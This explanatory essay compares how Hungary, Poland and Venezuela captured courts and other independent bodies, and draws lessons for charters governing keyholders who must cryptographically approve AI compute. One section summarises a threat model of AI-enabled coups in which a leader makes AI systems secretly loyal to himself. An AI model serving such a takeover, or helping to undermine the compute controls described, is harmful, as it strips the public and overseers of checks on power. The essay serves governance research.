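# How governments captured independent institutions, and what that means for choosing AI keyholders

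## Independent institutions, capture, and the idea of AI keyholders

An independent public institution is a body that exercises state power without taking orders from the government of the day. Courts are the oldest kind. Most democracies have added election commissions, central banks and media regulators, and many have judicial councils, which nominate, promote or discipline judges so that politicians do not. Politicians usually help choose the members of these bodies. Once in office, the members make their own decisions, some of which go against the people who chose them.

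Governments accept this partly because ministers would otherwise make some decisions in which they have a stake, such as counting the votes in their own re-election. The case for independent central banks rests more on credibility. A government may promise low inflation and mean it, but cheap credit is popular just before an election, and lenders and trade unions who foresee the temptation will raise interest rates and wage claims in advance. The promise becomes believable when somebody who does not face that election sets the rate. Governments also act out of self-interest, since a party that expects to lose power one day will want fair courts when it does. That motive fades once a party has a majority large enough to rewrite the rules, or stops expecting to lose.

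Formal independence means the protections an institution has on paper, such as fixed terms and limits on dismissal. The European Central Bank has a great deal of it. Its executive board members serve a single eight-year term, and only the EU's Court of Justice can remove them early, for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions for the job.

An institution is independent in practice if it decides against the government when its rules require it to, and the government obeys. The UK Supreme Court has little formal protection, since an ordinary act of Parliament could abolish it. Yet in September 2019 it ruled that the prime minister had suspended Parliament unlawfully, and Parliament sat again the next day.

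Capture means bringing a formally independent institution under the control of those it is meant to check, while leaving its name and most of its legal form intact. For example, after Poland's 2015 election, the new majority put three judges into seats on the Constitutional Tribunal that the outgoing parliament had already lawfully filled, and chose more judges as terms ran out. The tribunal kept its place in the constitution and went on issuing judgments. Capture can do more harm than abolition because it is harder to notice, and because a captured court still lends its authority to whatever the government wants approved.

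### Approval keys for AI chips

Several researchers have proposed a comparable check on AI development. The most capable AI systems need very large amounts of processing power, or compute. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that compute is a convenient point of control because large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of electricity, governments can restrict who gets the advanced chips, and the number of operations gives a rough measure of what a run may produce.

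A keyholder is a person or body whose cryptographic approval certain AI compute needs to run. Keyholders give approval by signing a digital message with a private key, which is a long secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one, so a chip with the public key built in can be designed to run only after receiving a valid signature. The number of keyholders who must sign is the threshold, written "k of n". A threshold of 5 of 9 requires any five of the nine keyholders to sign, and 3 of 3 requires all three. A keyholder charter is the set of rules that says who the keyholders are, how they are chosen and removed, and what they decide.

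One reason to want such a body is the danger that a single person ends up in sole command of very powerful AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, explains how this could happen. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. AI systems that outperform the best human experts in weapons design, strategy and hacking could replace these people. A head of state or the leader of an AI company could make the systems loyal to himself, openly or in secret, or keep everyone else from using them. The report recommends spreading authority over AI widely, for example through contracts that let companies and governments veto each other's most dangerous projects, and military command rules that require several senior officials to approve an order.

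The report acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It also predicts that exclusive access to advanced AI would help such a leader find legal weak points in constitutional safeguards. A keyholder body would have to withstand this kind of leader, who may have the votes to amend its charter and unusually good advice on how to do it.

### Who would hold the keys

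*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes a scheme in which several parties share control of the "start switch" for a large training run. It calls the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. Modified chips would begin processing a workload only after all the parties had signed it. Within one country, the parties could be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that needs more than one authorised person to open it. The paper notes that keyholders would need to know a good deal about a training run to judge it, and that the developer will regard much of that information as secret. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) puts the same mechanism in a treaty, under which the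 states that produce the latest chips could require manufacturers to build in multiparty approval.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, imagines a more specific scheme in his essay *d/acc* (January 2025). Industrial AI hardware would keep running only if it received all three required signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would apply to all devices at once, so the signatories could not keep one data centre running and stop another. Buterin wants the world to be able to cut its available compute by roughly 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency, and he regards the scheme as a stopgap.

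The all-or-nothing rule is meant to prevent a familiar weakness of regulation, the exemption for the military and its contractors. But a body that can only stop everything will come under enormous pressure never to use that power, a drawback Buterin does not dwell on. He also does not name the three bodies or say how to replace a signatory that has fallen under a government's control.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most elaborate design. Each AI chip would be enclosed with a small "guarantee processor" that checks the chip's work against a set of rules, and the enclosure would reveal or resist tampering. In Petrie and Aarne (2025), *Part II* of a series commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA, the processor accepts new rules only when enough pre-specified stakeholders have authorised them. An update could also change the conditions for accepting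 later updates.

Under this design, the keyholders mostly approve rules rather than individual training runs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect them to be major states or groups of states, whose public keys the manufacturer would load into the processor during assembly. All of them would have to sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months, and a chip without a current set would lock down or revert to a more restrictive one. To prevent a single state from coercing the others by refusing to sign, a smaller share of the approvers, perhaps a majority, could extend the rules already in force.

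Aarne and Petrie also consider a k of n vote among a wider membership, in which some states would have more votes than others and a large multinational company might have one. They doubt that major powers would accept this, because the other members could together throttle a type of chip that one state mainly uses. They add in a footnote that dividing a state's votes among several independent representatives wouldn't help much, since the state would have every reason to make them vote as a bloc. A government's incentive to control people who are meant to be independent of it is also the central problem of judicial independence.

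Two other features of the flexHEG proposals limit what keyholders could achieve by refusing. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), authorities could sign a particular workload as safe, and chips would then run it even under the most restrictive rules. Where a chip needs an operating licence, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could suffice, so the chip would stop working only if all of them withheld one.

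*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the licence mechanism at the level of circuits. Thousands of small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, would sit across the chip and control essential operations. Each block starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It produces a random number, and an authoriser signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls by one with every authorised operation. Whenever the allowance is zero, the block halts the logic it controls. Because this doesn't require an "off" signal, it would work even if someone had stolen the chip and shielded it from the network.

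Petrie says almost nothing about who the authoriser should be. In a footnote, he puts the question out of scope and mentions domestic regulators or the parties to an international agreement as options. He does recommend a quorum of independent parties, but as a defence against the theft of a key, and a government that replaces the keyholders doesn't need to steal one.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, would give the decision to a broad electorate of people whom a deployed AI agent affects. Supporters and objectors spend a special currency, and each side's score is calculated by adding up the square roots of its contributions and squaring the sum, which rewards numbers over wealth. Five supporters who give 4 each score 100 and outweigh one objector who gives 36. If supporters win by a large enough margin, a signed licence releases compute to the agent for a limited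 period. The scheme excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm and relies instead on a safety ceiling that somebody outside the vote must certify. So even this design needs an authority that the participants can trust, and it leaves open who appoints that authority.

No keyholder body of the kind these authors describe is known to exist as of October 2026. The hardware is not ready either. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms and found that the international proposals depend on technology that does "not yet exist at governance grade". He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, plus four more years for them to spread. Petrie and Aarne set 2027 as a goal for deployment, but they roughly estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ordinary ones at the frontier, starting when a manufacturer begins work. Firmware changes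 to existing chips would be quicker but less secure. The delay leaves time to work on the charter, which the technical papers cover in much less detail than the circuits.

### Telling capture from ordinary reform

Parliaments change the rules for independent bodies quite often, so a charter that treated every change as an attack would be useless. A 1993 act lowered the retirement age of Britain's senior judges from 75 to 70, but exempted judges already in office when the new age took effect. It therefore forced no sitting judge out, and the ministers who proposed it could not know which government would fill the vacancies it would eventually create.

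Hungary and Poland later lowered their own judges' retirement ages with laws that showed two signs of capture. The laws applied to incumbents, meaning the members in office when a government begins to change an institution, and they took effect so soon that the government that passed them could expect to shape the replacements. The Polish law on the Supreme Court showed a third sign, discretion over exceptions, because it let the president decide which of the affected judges could stay. Such discretion does damage even when the president is generous, because a judge who stays knows that he or she owes the position to the president.

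The last sign is a rule written in general terms that in practice applies to one person. In 2011 Hungary's parliament required the president of its highest court to have at least five years' experience as a judge in Hungary, and years on an international court did not count. The sitting president, András Baka, had spent 17 years at the European Court of Human Rights. He lost the post three and a half years before his term was due to end. The government said the court had new tasks and was in effect a new institution.

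None of these signs is proof, because a parliament that discovers widespread bribery in a court will also want to act quickly against incumbents. But a law that shows all four is hard to explain except as an attempt to choose who sits. One kind of capture shows none of these signs. A government that stays in office long enough can fill each seat with a loyalist as it falls vacant, and no single appointment will look irregular.

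Governments accused of capture usually reply that they are making an unaccountable body answer to the voters. This reply has some merit. Judges and central bankers can block a programme that millions of people voted for, and voters cannot remove them. Security of tenure (the rule that a member can be removed early only for serious cause and by a fair procedure) protects lazy and partisan members as well as brave ones. An earlier majority usually created these protections. It had no better claim to rule than the present one, and it may have used its last months to fill seats with its friends. In Poland, the outgoing parliament of 2015 elected two judges to seats that would not fall vacant until after the election, and the Constitutional Tribunal held this unconstitutional. The new majority had a real grievance, but it then denied seats to three judges who had been lawfully elected.

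The argument would be even stronger against AI keyholders. A court can strike down a law, but keyholders could halt a whole industry, and no electorate would have chosen them. Sastry and colleagues concede that multiparty control might give enormous power to everyone who holds a veto, and that well-meant vetoes have often blocked useful progress. A charter that could not be lawfully reformed would also encourage people to try to change it unlawfully.

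Much of the conflict goes away if a majority may change the rules but must leave sitting members in place until their terms end. The majority can then make its reforms without choosing who leaves. The drawback is that a keyholder who turns out to be incompetent, or too close to one company, would also stay until the term ends, and a few years is a long time in AI development.

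## Who can rewrite or abolish the institution

Somebody has the power to change the rules on fixed terms, dismissal and appointments. If one party can change them alone, a judge with a nine-year term will serve all nine years only if that party lets her. Constitutions therefore usually require a supermajority, a share of votes above one half, for amendments, in the expectation that no single party will reach it and rivals will have to agree. In Hungary the required share was two thirds, and one party and its junior ally reached it in April 2010.

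Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's conservative party, ran on a joint list with the small Christian Democratic party and won 52.7 percent of the vote, which gave the list 263 of the 386 seats, or 68.1 percent. In *The Trajectory of Democracy*, her testimony to a US commission on security and human rights in Europe, Scheppele (2013) blames the combination of two rules. The election law gave the winner extra seats to help it form a stable government, and a single two-thirds vote in the one-chamber parliament could change the constitution, with no referendum required. An amendment needed 258 votes, five fewer than Fidesz and its ally held.

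*Continuity with Deficiencies* (Jakab and Sonnevend, 2013) explains why the amendment rule was lax. The ruling communists and the opposition rewrote the 1949 constitution together in 1989 as a temporary document, and they left it easy to change so that the parties in the first freely elected parliament could replace it. Those parties never agreed on a replacement, and the provisional rule stayed in force for two decades.

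### A lock that did not cover itself

Hungary had one stronger safeguard. In the mid-1990s, a coalition with its own two-thirds majority added Article 24(5), which required four fifths of all members of parliament to approve the detailed rules for preparing a new constitution. That meant 309 of 386 votes, and Fidesz and its ally were 46 short. They would have needed either the Socialists, who had 59 seats, or the far-right Jobbik, which had 47. Even if the clause had held, it would have forced them to bargain with only one rival, possibly Jobbik.

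Fidesz did not need a bargain, because its two-thirds majority could delete the four-fifths requirement, and according to Scheppele it did so one month into its term. Article 24(3) allowed two thirds of the members to change the constitution, and Article 24(5), which set the four-fifths requirement, did not exempt itself from that rule. So 258 votes, too few to satisfy the requirement, were enough to repeal it and then to adopt a new constitution. Parliament adopted one on 18 April 2011 by 262 votes to 44, with one abstention (D&T, *New constitution passed*, 2011). The Socialists and the green party LMP boycotted the vote.

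The legality of the repeal is disputed. The political theorist Andrew Arato, writing on the law blog I-CONnect, called it invalid. He argued that a four-fifths rule must implicitly protect itself from repeal by a smaller majority, because otherwise parliament could choose to use two thirds instead. A reader who was discussing the US constitution replied that even without this protection, such a clause forces politicians to attack the safeguard openly and slows them down. Arato answered that a majority could avoid the delay by repealing the clause and changing what it protected in one package.

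Arato's argument is stronger where one chamber can pass an amendment in a few weeks, as in Hungary. But he acknowledges a weakness in it. The parliament of the 1990s intended the four-fifths rule to expire, but put the expiry date in the accompanying legislation rather than in the constitution. Fidesz could therefore say that it was removing a leftover rule. Arato replies that if the rule had already lapsed, Fidesz had no need to repeal it.

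The opposition never tested the point in court. The Constitutional Court reviewed ordinary laws but had already held that it could not review constitutional amendments. So the clause lacked both wording that covered its own repeal and a body willing to enforce it. South Africa's constitution has such wording, because changing its founding values requires the support of 75 percent of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces, and changing that requirement takes the same support.

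The drawback of an effective lock is that a minority can block the replacement of a provisional constitution. Under Hungary's four-fifths rule, 78 members, about a fifth of parliament, could have done so indefinitely. The government had reasons for wanting to replace the constitution. Hungarian Review's *The Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2014) points out that it still bore the label "20th Act of 1949" and that the dictator Mátyás Rákosi had signed the original. Fidesz presented the new text as the completion of the change of regime begun in 1989.

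Accounts differ on whether voters had asked for a new constitution. Scheppele says Fidesz never announced a new constitutional system during the campaign, and Jakab and Sonnevend also say it made no such intention explicit. Osvat and Osvat (2011) say Orbán made the plan clear in speeches and interviews, and the other parties warned of it between the two rounds of voting. Either way, voters could not have approved the text, because Fidesz had not written it yet.

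Orbán's opponents have since gained the same power. Uitz reports in *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy* that the new Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in April 2026 with 53 percent of the vote. Tisza benefited from the electoral system, which Fidesz had made more majoritarian, as Halmai notes in *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary* (2018). In July Tisza's majority removed the president of the republic with one sentence in a constitutional amendment.

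The government said the changes were urgent and promised to consult widely on a full new constitution later. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Rushed Constitutional Changes Undermine Rule of Law* (2026) objected that the public had only five days to comment. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, believe the president's conduct could justify his removal, but they fault the government for giving almost no reasons. If one party can reach the threshold alone, the threshold doesn't protect officials' terms, regardless of which party it is.

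### Renaming a court to remove its president

Abolishing a court attracts attention. It is easier to replace it with a successor that keeps the same building and judges, and to end only the terms of officials the government wants to remove. Hungary ended András Baka's term this way. Parliament had elected him president of the Supreme Court in June 2009 for six years. He also chaired the judicial council, a role that legally obliged him to comment on bills affecting the courts. He criticised several, including one to lower the retirement age for judges. In August 2011 he challenged a law on court procedure before the Constitutional Court, which no Supreme Court president had done before, and he won in December.

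The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Baka v. Hungary* (2016) sets out how Baka lost the presidency of Hungary's highest court. The new constitution of April 2011 gave the court its historical name, the Kúria (Curia), from 1 January 2012, but did not say what would happen to the sitting president. Gergely Gulyás, a leading Fidesz member of parliament, said on the radio that only the name would change and the president would stay.

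The Venice Commission gives non-binding advice on constitutional law. It belongs to the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that also set up the court in Strasbourg. In June the commission asked Hungary not to use the transitional rules to end the terms of people already in office. The government promised in July not to do so unduly. As late as October, the state secretary for justice said that the legislation would give no legal ground for replacing the chief justice.

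On 3 November Baka told parliament that the planned powers of a new official in charge of court administration were unconstitutional. By the end of the year parliament had written his removal into law and elected his successor:

| Date in 2011 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 November | An amendment to the courts bill requires the Curia's president to have served at least five years as a judge |
| 19 November | Gulyás proposes that parliament elect the Curia's president by the end of the year |
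| 20 November | Two leading members of the majority propose ending Baka's term when the new constitution takes effect |
| 23 November | Another member proposes writing the same exception into the courts bill, which until then had let court presidents finish their terms |
| 28 November | Parliament passes the courts bill and the election deadline |
| 13 December | Parliament elects Péter Darák as president of the Curia |
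| 30 December | Parliament adopts the transitional provisions that end Baka's term |

Individual members of parliament had put forward the three November proposals to replace Baka. As Scheppele explains, bills from individual members skipped the public consultation that government bills required. His presidency ended on 1 January 2012, three and a half years early, and Baka stayed on as head of one of the court's civil divisions.

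The five-year rule kept Baka out of the election by ignoring his 17 years in Strasbourg. Fidesz hardly needed the rule, since electing the Curia's president took two thirds of parliament and the party could have voted for someone else. But the rule spared the majority from rejecting a well-qualified candidate by name. Darák's nine-year term was long enough to run past the next two elections.

The government was right that Baka's job had changed. He had combined judicial work with managing the whole court system, and the reform gave these roles to different people. The Curia also gained powers, such as reviewing local council regulations. Separating the two roles was defensible and would have justified taking the management role away from Baka, but it does not explain why he could not keep the judicial one. The Venice Commission found the government's argument unconvincing and noted that all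 the other Supreme Court judges had kept their seats.

Baka's deputy also lost his position and challenged this in the Constitutional Court, which rejected his complaint in March 2013 by eight votes to seven. By then Fidesz had selected nine of the court's 15 judges, by Scheppele's count. The majority accepted that terms longer than a government's were a guarantee of judicial independence, but held that an important change in an institution's tasks could justify ending a term early, since the new tasks might need someone with different experience and attitudes. The majority reasoned that the deputy's term could end too, because the president's tasks had changed and the deputy had to stand in for him and have his trust.

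The seven dissenting judges replied that the deputy's position had not really changed, because he had always stood in for the president in running the Supreme Court and never in the judicial council. If new tasks are a sufficient reason to end a term, as the majority held, then parliament can remove an official by changing the institution's tasks, which parliament itself decides.

Baka could not bring even this kind of case. His removal was written into the constitution, and Human Rights House Foundation notes that no court, including the Constitutional Court, could review a constitutional provision. He went to the European Court of Human Rights, whose Grand Chamber ruled in his favour in June 2016. It found that Hungary had denied him access to a court and violated his freedom of expression, because his public criticism had led to his removal. According to *Baka v. Hungary (Eur. Ct. H.R.)*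 (2017), the court did not consider the changes to the post fundamental enough to justify ending his term.

Hungary had to pay Baka 70,000 euros in damages and 30,000 euros in costs. The court could not give him his post back, as Halmai (2017) explains in *The Early Retirement Age of the Hungarian Judges*. Because it was deciding an individual complaint, it also could not rule on the independence of Hungary's judiciary as such. In any case, Baka's original term had ended a year and a day before the judgment. He returned to high office in August 2026, as president of Hungary, because of a change of government rather than the judgment.

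### Two smaller bodies

Hungary treated its data protection commissioner, András Jóri, in much the same way. Parliament had elected him to a six-year term in 2008. On 1 January 2012, Hungary replaced his office with a new data protection authority, ending his term almost three years early. The European Commission sued, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in April 2014, in case C-288/12.

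An EU directive required data protection supervisors to act with "complete independence". Hungary argued that it had moved to a different institutional model. The court agreed that a state may choose and later change its model, but said that it must let the sitting supervisor finish the term unless a ground for removal already in the law applies. Otherwise supervisors would work under the threat of reorganisation and might start obeying the government in advance.

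This is the opposite of what the Hungarian Constitutional Court had decided a year earlier, and it is the better rule. It leaves a parliament free to reform an institution but removes the temptation to do so just to create a vacancy. The ruling came too late to protect Jóri, who received compensation while the head of the new authority stayed in office.

The national election committee's rules had been designed to give it members from across the political spectrum, according to Scheppele. In 2010, within months of taking office, the new majority changed the law to cut short the terms of the members whom parliament had elected, and chose new ones. The committee kept its name and duties. Renaming an institution can help justify replacing its members, but the power that matters is the power to change when their terms end.

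### Venezuela's constituent assembly

In Hungary, the majority at least followed the written procedure for amendments. Hugo Chávez, who became president of Venezuela in February 1999, could not have done so, because his supporters were a minority in Congress and the 1961 constitution gave Congress a central role in any amendment. He proposed to bypass Congress with a constituent assembly, an elected body that would write a new constitution, although the 1961 constitution did not provide for such an assembly.

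In January 1999 the Supreme Court allowed a referendum on whether to call an assembly, reasoning that sovereignty belongs to the people. In April it tried to limit the assembly's power by ordering the removal of wording that would have made that power "original", meaning not bound by the existing constitution. Voters approved the assembly that month by a very large majority, with turnout below 40 percent.

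The assembly's voting system then magnified Chávez's lead far more than Hungary's would later magnify Fidesz's. Voters could choose several candidates, and those with the most votes won. Chávez's side gave its supporters lists of candidates to pick, while its opponents split their votes among many names. His candidates won more than nine tenths of the 131 seats. Estimates of their share of the vote run from a little over half to about two thirds, depending on how one counts ballots with several choices.

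In August the assembly claimed the original power that the Supreme Court had ruled out, and declared a judicial emergency that let it dismiss judges. The Supreme Court voted eight to six to accept the decree. Its president, Cecilia Sosa, resigned and said that the court had killed itself to avoid being murdered. In December voters approved the new constitution, which provided for a Supreme Tribunal of Justice. A week later the assembly abolished both Congress and the Supreme Court through a transitional decree that had not been on the ballot. The assembly appointed the new tribunal's judges itself.

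Chávez's supporters said that the courts were corrupt and that the old parties would never reform them. Many Venezuelans who distrusted Chávez agreed about the courts. There is also a serious argument that the people must be able to replace a constitution whose amendment rules protect the politicians in power. But an assembly that recognises no existing law can dismiss the officials who might object to how it writes the new constitution, and Venezuela had no institution left that could confine it to drafting. The Supreme Court had permitted a procedure outside the constitution in January, which made its later attempt to limit that procedure much harder to defend.

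### Poland without a constitutional majority

Poland's Law and Justice party won 37.6 percent of the vote in October 2015 and 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house, enough to govern alone but not to change the constitution. An amendment needs two thirds of the votes in that house, or 307 if everyone attends, as well as a majority in the Senate. So the government had to work with ordinary statutes, and the 1997 constitution stayed as it was.

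The case of Małgorzata Gersdorf, Baka's Polish counterpart, shows the difference most clearly. The constitution gave her a six-year term as president of the Supreme Court, running until 2020. In 2018 the government claimed that a statute lowering the judges' retirement age had ended her term. She replied that a statute could not shorten a term that the constitution guaranteed, and kept coming to work. After the EU's Court of Justice intervened, parliament reversed the law, and she completed her term. Baka could not have made the same argument, because the provision that removed him was part of the constitution.

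The unchanged constitution also gave other Polish judges grounds to call the new laws unlawful, and many did. But it did not stop the government from taking over the Constitutional Tribunal, whose job was to enforce it. In March 2016 the tribunal struck down a statute reorganising its own work, and the government refused to publish the judgment, which could not take effect until it was published. By the end of the year the tribunal had a president the government favoured.

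In 2017, under its new president, the tribunal ruled that the existing way of choosing the judicial council's judge members was unconstitutional. Parliament then passed a statute that ended the sitting members' terms, even though the constitution set those terms at four years. The members had the same kind of formal protection as Gersdorf, but nobody in Poland with the authority to strike down the statute was willing to do so.

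A high threshold therefore protected the wording of Poland's constitution and some of the people who could rely on it. But the constitution needed an independent body to enforce it, and the government could capture that body with a simple majority. Hungary's constitutional changes were harder to reverse, because a successor would have needed two thirds of the seats to undo them. A later Polish parliament could repeal the statutes with a simple majority, provided that the president signed.

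### The rule for a keyholder charter

A keyholder charter should state that its amendment rule also governs changes to that rule. Amendments should require the consent of several separately chosen bodies, so that no party can gain control of the charter by winning one election. If a new institution takes over the work, the sitting keyholders should move to it for the rest of their terms, even if its name or tasks differ. New eligibility rules should apply only to later appointments. The charter should also name an outside body that can declare an amendment invalid, and protect that body's members by the same rule.

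## Who nominates and appoints the members

If a government controls who replaces the sitting members, protecting those members only delays capture. When nine members serve nine-year terms and one term ends each year, a party that fills every vacancy will have chosen a majority after five years, without dismissing anyone or changing the rules. With judges the effect can start sooner, because the body that selects new judges often decides promotions too. A judge already in office who wants a seat on a higher court then has a reason to please that body.

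The power to nominate can matter more than the power to appoint. Poland's president appoints the country's judges, but *How to Save a Supreme Court in a Rule of Law Crisis* (2020) explains that the constitution lets him appoint only people whom the National Council of the Judiciary has proposed.

### Poland's National Council of the Judiciary

The council's 25 members are 15 judges, the presidents of the Supreme Court and the Supreme Administrative Court, six members of parliament, the justice minister and a representative of the president. Bodnar (2026) writes in *The National Council of the Judiciary in Poland* that judges had generally elected the 15 themselves since the council began in 1989. Bodnar is involved in the dispute, since he tried to restore that system as justice minister from 2023 to 2025, but the EU court describes the old practice the same way.

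The constitution did not clearly require that judges elect the judicial members. Article 187 provides for 15 judges "chosen from amongst the judges", which specifies who is eligible but not who chooses them, and it leaves the method to an ordinary statute. Under the same article, the two chambers of parliament choose the six parliamentary members. One can therefore argue that the drafters would have mentioned parliament again if they had wanted it to choose the judges. In 2007, the Constitutional Tribunal interpreted the clause to mean election by judges, ten years before it ruled against that system.

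In December 2017 the Law and Justice party used the gap to let the Sejm, the lower house, choose the 15 members, in the same statute that ended the sitting members' terms. Groups of 25 judges or 2,000 citizens could propose candidates, and each parliamentary party had a right to at least one name on the list. The Sejm needed a three-fifths majority to approve the list, but if the vote fell short, an absolute majority was enough. The change raised the number of council members who were politicians or owed their seats to politicians from eight to 23.

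The government said that judges had run the council as a closed guild and that a body with so much public power needed some link to the voters. It pointed to Spain, where parliament also elects the judges on the judicial council. But in Spain each chamber must approve them by a three-fifths majority, even after a failed vote, so a governing party normally has to negotiate.

Once parliament had filled the new council in 2018, the government could change the courts as ordinary vacancies arose. It also created vacancies. For example, it set up a Disciplinary Chamber in the Supreme Court and barred the court's existing judges from sitting in it, so the new council proposed every member. The council's nominations then began to affect its own membership. The First President of the Supreme Court has a seat on the council, and Małgorzata Manowska, who took that post in 2020, had joined the court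 on the new council's nomination. In May 2026 the court's judges proposed five candidates to succeed her. All five had joined after 2018, Bodnar notes, and most of the judges appointed earlier had boycotted the meeting.

### How the European courts judged the council

The leading case on selecting bodies is A.K., which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in November 2019. Polish judges had challenged their forced retirement, and a new law sent such disputes to the Disciplinary Chamber. The Supreme Court's labour chamber asked the Court of Justice whether a chamber whose members were chosen in this way was an independent court.

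The EU court saw nothing wrong with a president appointing judges, provided that they are free from pressure afterwards. It accepted that a judicial council can make appointments more objective by limiting the president's choice, but only if the council is itself independent of parliament, the government and the president. To find out whether it is, a national court should consider several circumstances together:

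- whether the new members took over before their predecessors' terms had ended;
- whether politicians now choose members whom judges used to choose;
- whether there were irregularities in the appointment of particular members;
- how the council has actually used its powers;
- whether anyone can challenge its nominations in court, given that nobody could challenge the president's appointments.

Any one of these might be acceptable alone. Judging them together deals with the Spanish comparison, because a rule that is harmless in one country can be part of a takeover in another. But it gives drafters no clear rule to copy. *How to Save a Supreme Court in a Rule of Law Crisis* points out that even specialists could not tell from the judgment whether court review of nominations is required or only one factor among several.

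The EU court also left the decision to the Polish judges. In December 2019 the labour chamber ruled that the council was not independent of politicians and that the Disciplinary Chamber was not a court under EU law. The government rejected the ruling, and the council went on nominating judges.

The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view. In July 2021 it ruled for Joanna Reczkowicz, a barrister who had lost a case before the Disciplinary Chamber. It found that the chamber was not a "tribunal established by law", because the council that proposed its judges lacked independence. In March 2022 it ruled for Jan Grzęda, one of the judges whose council terms the 2017 statute had ended, because Poland had given him no way to contest this in court. In 2023 it told Poland to fix its whole system for appointing judges, after a chamber made up of the council's nominees had overturned a final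 judgment in favour of Lech Wałęsa, the former president.

### The 2015 dispute over the Constitutional Tribunal

The Sejm elects the Constitutional Tribunal's 15 judges directly, so there was no nominating council to capture. Each judge serves a single nine-year term, so judges elected by two or three different parliaments usually sit together. In 2015, however, five terms ended within five weeks, just after a general election.

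Civic Platform, the liberal party that had governed since 2007, lost the presidency to Andrzej Duda of Law and Justice in May and looked likely to lose the parliamentary election in October as well. In June its majority passed a new law on the tribunal. The law normally required nominations three months before a vacancy, but a transitional clause set a special deadline for 2015, which allowed the outgoing Sejm to fill all five seats. The European Court of Human Rights' *Xero Flor w Polsce sp. z o.o. v. Poland* (2021) sets out what followed:

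| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 October 2015 | The outgoing Sejm elects five judges, three for seats that fall vacant on 6 November and two for seats that fall vacant in December |
| 25 October | Law and Justice wins the election |
| 12 November | The new Sejm meets for the first time; Duda has not sworn in any of the five |
| 25 November | The Sejm declares that the October elections have no legal effect |
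| 2 December | The Sejm elects five judges of its own, and Duda swears in four of them that night |
| 3 December | The tribunal rules that the outgoing Sejm could fill the three November seats but not the two December ones, and that the president must swear in judges without delay |
| 9 December | The tribunal rules out new nominations for the three November seats; Duda swears in the fifth judge |

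The tribunal ruled that the parliament in office on the day a seat falls vacant elects the new judge. Two of Law and Justice's five judges could therefore take their seats, and they did so in January 2016. The other three had no vacant seats to fill, so the tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, would not let them hear cases. Duda never swore in the three judges whom the previous Sejm had elected.

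Kida and Romanowski's *The War over the Constitutional Tribunal* is an openly partisan defence of Law and Justice, and Marcin Romanowski was a deputy justice minister in the party's government. They say the outgoing majority knew it would probably lose and wanted its own side's judges in all 15 seats to block the next government's programme. They also argue that a judge's election is complete only once the president has sworn the judge in, so the new Sejm had to start again, because under the Polish custom of discontinuity unfinished parliamentary business lapses when a term ends. In their view, the December rulings concerned statutes and did not affect the election of particular people. The tribunal itself declined to review the Sejm's resolutions in January 2016, saying it had no power to do so.

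The argument about the oath is weaker than the complaint about the two December seats. The election of the other three judges was unfinished only because Duda had refused to swear them in. If his refusal could make an election lapse, any president could veto a judge by waiting for parliament's term to end, even though the constitution gives the election to the Sejm alone. The tribunal also wrote on 3 December that nothing prevented the three from being sworn in. Kida and Romanowski reply that this passage is in the judgment's reasoning, which they say is not binding.

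A change of president at the tribunal settled the matter in practice. Rzepliński's term ended on 19 December 2016. The next day, under a new law, Duda made Julia Przyłębska, one of the judges elected in December 2015, acting president. She immediately admitted the three disputed judges. The judges met the same day to propose candidates for the permanent post. Fourteen attended, but eight refused to vote because a colleague was absent. Three of the six who voted were the judges she had just admitted. Duda then appointed Przyłębska. In October 2017 a five-judge panel that included two of the three upheld the law that had put them on the bench.

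The Strasbourg case arose after boar and deer damaged turf belonging to a company, Xero Flor, which thought the rules on compensation were unconstitutional. In July 2017 a panel of the tribunal ended the company's case by three votes to two. One of the panel's judges, Mariusz Muszyński, held a disputed seat. Applying a test from an earlier Icelandic case, the Strasbourg court considered whether there was a manifest breach of national law, whether the breach concerned a fundamental rule of appointment, and whether national courts had effectively reviewed it. In May 2021 the court found that the company's case had not been heard by a tribunal established by law. Verfassungsblog (2021) observed that the same reasoning applies to the other two judges in disputed seats. Kida and Romanowski rely on the lack of any Polish procedure for annulling a judge's election, but here that lack counted against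 Poland because it meant that nobody had put the breach right.

The EU's case, C-448/23, concerned the tribunal as a whole. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that the appointments of the three judges and of the president had broken fundamental rules, and that the tribunal is therefore not an independent and impartial court (*The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law*, 2025). A former Law and Justice prime minister condemned the judgment as a "usurpation" of power (Notes from Poland, *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law rules EU court*, 2025). The judgment came ten years after the three judges were appointed. The legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski points out that the defect had passed to their successors, two of whom were still on the bench (Verfassungsblog, *The CJEU Versus the Constitutional Tribunal in Poland*, 2025).

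### Committees that one side controls

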